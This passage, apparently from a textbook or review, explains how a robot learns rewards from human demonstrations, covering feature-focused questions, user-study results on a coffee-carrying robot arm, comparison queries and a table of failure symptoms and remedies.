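The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose a room contains the laptop but no rug, and the straight route takes the usual 2 steps and the detour 4. A distracted teacher goes straight five times. The robot then asks about the laptop, and the teacher takes the detour three times. A learner that treats all eight trips alike at β = 1 estimates the laptop's penalty at 1.5, which is less than the penalty for two extra steps, so it goes straight. If the learner sets the laptop's β to zero for the first five trips, only the three detours affect its estimate of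 the laptop's penalty, and they all push the estimate up.

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ with a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The true reward depended on distance to a laptop and a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then gave up to five more demonstrations. To score a learned reward, the researchers used it to choose 20 trajectories from the test set, averaged their true rewards, and divided by the range of true rewards in that set.

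ASQ recovered the reward faster than asking about random features in all four cases with one neglected feature. It still had an advantage when two features were neglected, though the size of the advantage varied. With four irrelevant objects added, it matched or beat the random methods throughout. Neglecting height above the table did little harm. The score was high from the start in that case because attending to the other three features happened to produce good trajectories. The simulated teacher followed the β model exactly, so these results can't show whether people do.

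### The user study

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each gave new demonstrations in three conditions, in which the robot named the feature it was unsure about, just asked for a demonstration, or first performed the task as it had learned to. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed first set and measured the change in the score.

| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Separate β for the new demonstrations? | Mean change in normalised reward |
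|---|---|---|
| Named the feature | Yes | +0.021 |
| Only asked for a demonstration | No | −0.018 |
| Performed the task first | No | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | No | −0.017 |

The first condition was significantly better than the next two, but it was also the only one of the three that used the weighted likelihood. Without the weighting, naming the feature did no better than the alternatives. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (every p ≥ 0.183), though they still favoured naming the feature.

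The study therefore supports the combination of the question and the weighting. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after the robot has named a feature, because otherwise it can't identify what the person attended to. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show that asking improves the demonstrations themselves. The gain was also small, about 2 per cent of the range of true rewards.

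The robot's question hardly changed people's average distance from the object it named, but it led them to pay less attention to everything else. For example, when the robot asked about distance to the person, the spread in distance to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as in the unguided condition. People who watched the robot perform the task often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

The wording of the question was also ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to it, while others moved as far away as they could. A picture of the intended behaviour might help. Participants reported similar workloads in all three conditions. Five preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

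In this study, the robot always named the right feature, so the results don't show what happens when detection fails. The researchers also told participants all four objectives and reminded them before each condition. Participants didn't have to discover what they wanted and weren't free to be indifferent to the laptop, so the study couldn't test whether the question distinguishes neglect from indifference.

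ASQ also reverses the roles used in the rest of the field, since the robot explains and the person demonstrates. The likelihood doesn't use the person's words. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. The earlier likelihoods could use an answer such as "Yes, I don't want coffee near the laptop" as an explanation.

### Asking for a comparison instead

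Asking for new demonstrations gives more work to someone who has already struggled to give good ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps the variance test but has the robot show the person two trajectories and ask which is better. The prior for these questions retains what the robot learned from the demonstrations about well-attended features, is flat for neglected ones and is concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. The robot then picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually one whose trajectories differ in a neglected feature.

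In simulation, this prior improved the score after five questions by an average of 13 per cent over standard preference learning that started from the same demonstrations. When the robot wrongly classed a feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse estimate, which it could correct only by asking more questions.

When told to focus on the neglected feature, the simulated person ignored everything else, so the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. With one neglected feature, the score rose over the first few questions and then fell.

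In a second study with 12 people, the new prior and the instruction to focus each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer, though one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The robot again had the correct list of neglected features. Participants reported much lower physical demand than the people who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

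### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Assumption that is probably false | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards fitted to actions and to words differ only in scale | One β describes both | Fit a separate β for each |
| Those rewards disagree about which feature matters | The words and the actions reflect the same reward | Keep a broader set of rewards and test in a room that separates the features |
| The teacher's reasons vary more than the model predicts | The teacher reliably reports the real reason | Allow for made-up reasons and estimate how common they are |
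| The robot's route changes with λ | The evidence is strong enough to settle the choice | Ask a question or observe a trip that separates the remaining candidates |
| The robot does well in the first room and badly in the next | The demonstrations separated features that occurred together | Remove one feature at a time and observe the teacher again |
| The teacher takes the detour in an empty room | The choice of route reflects the reward | Include habit in the model of the teacher |
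| A feature varies widely across demonstrations | The teacher attended to every feature | Ask about that feature and give it its own β |
| The teacher rejects every explanation the learner offers | The learner has the features the teacher cares about | Ask what is missing and add a feature |
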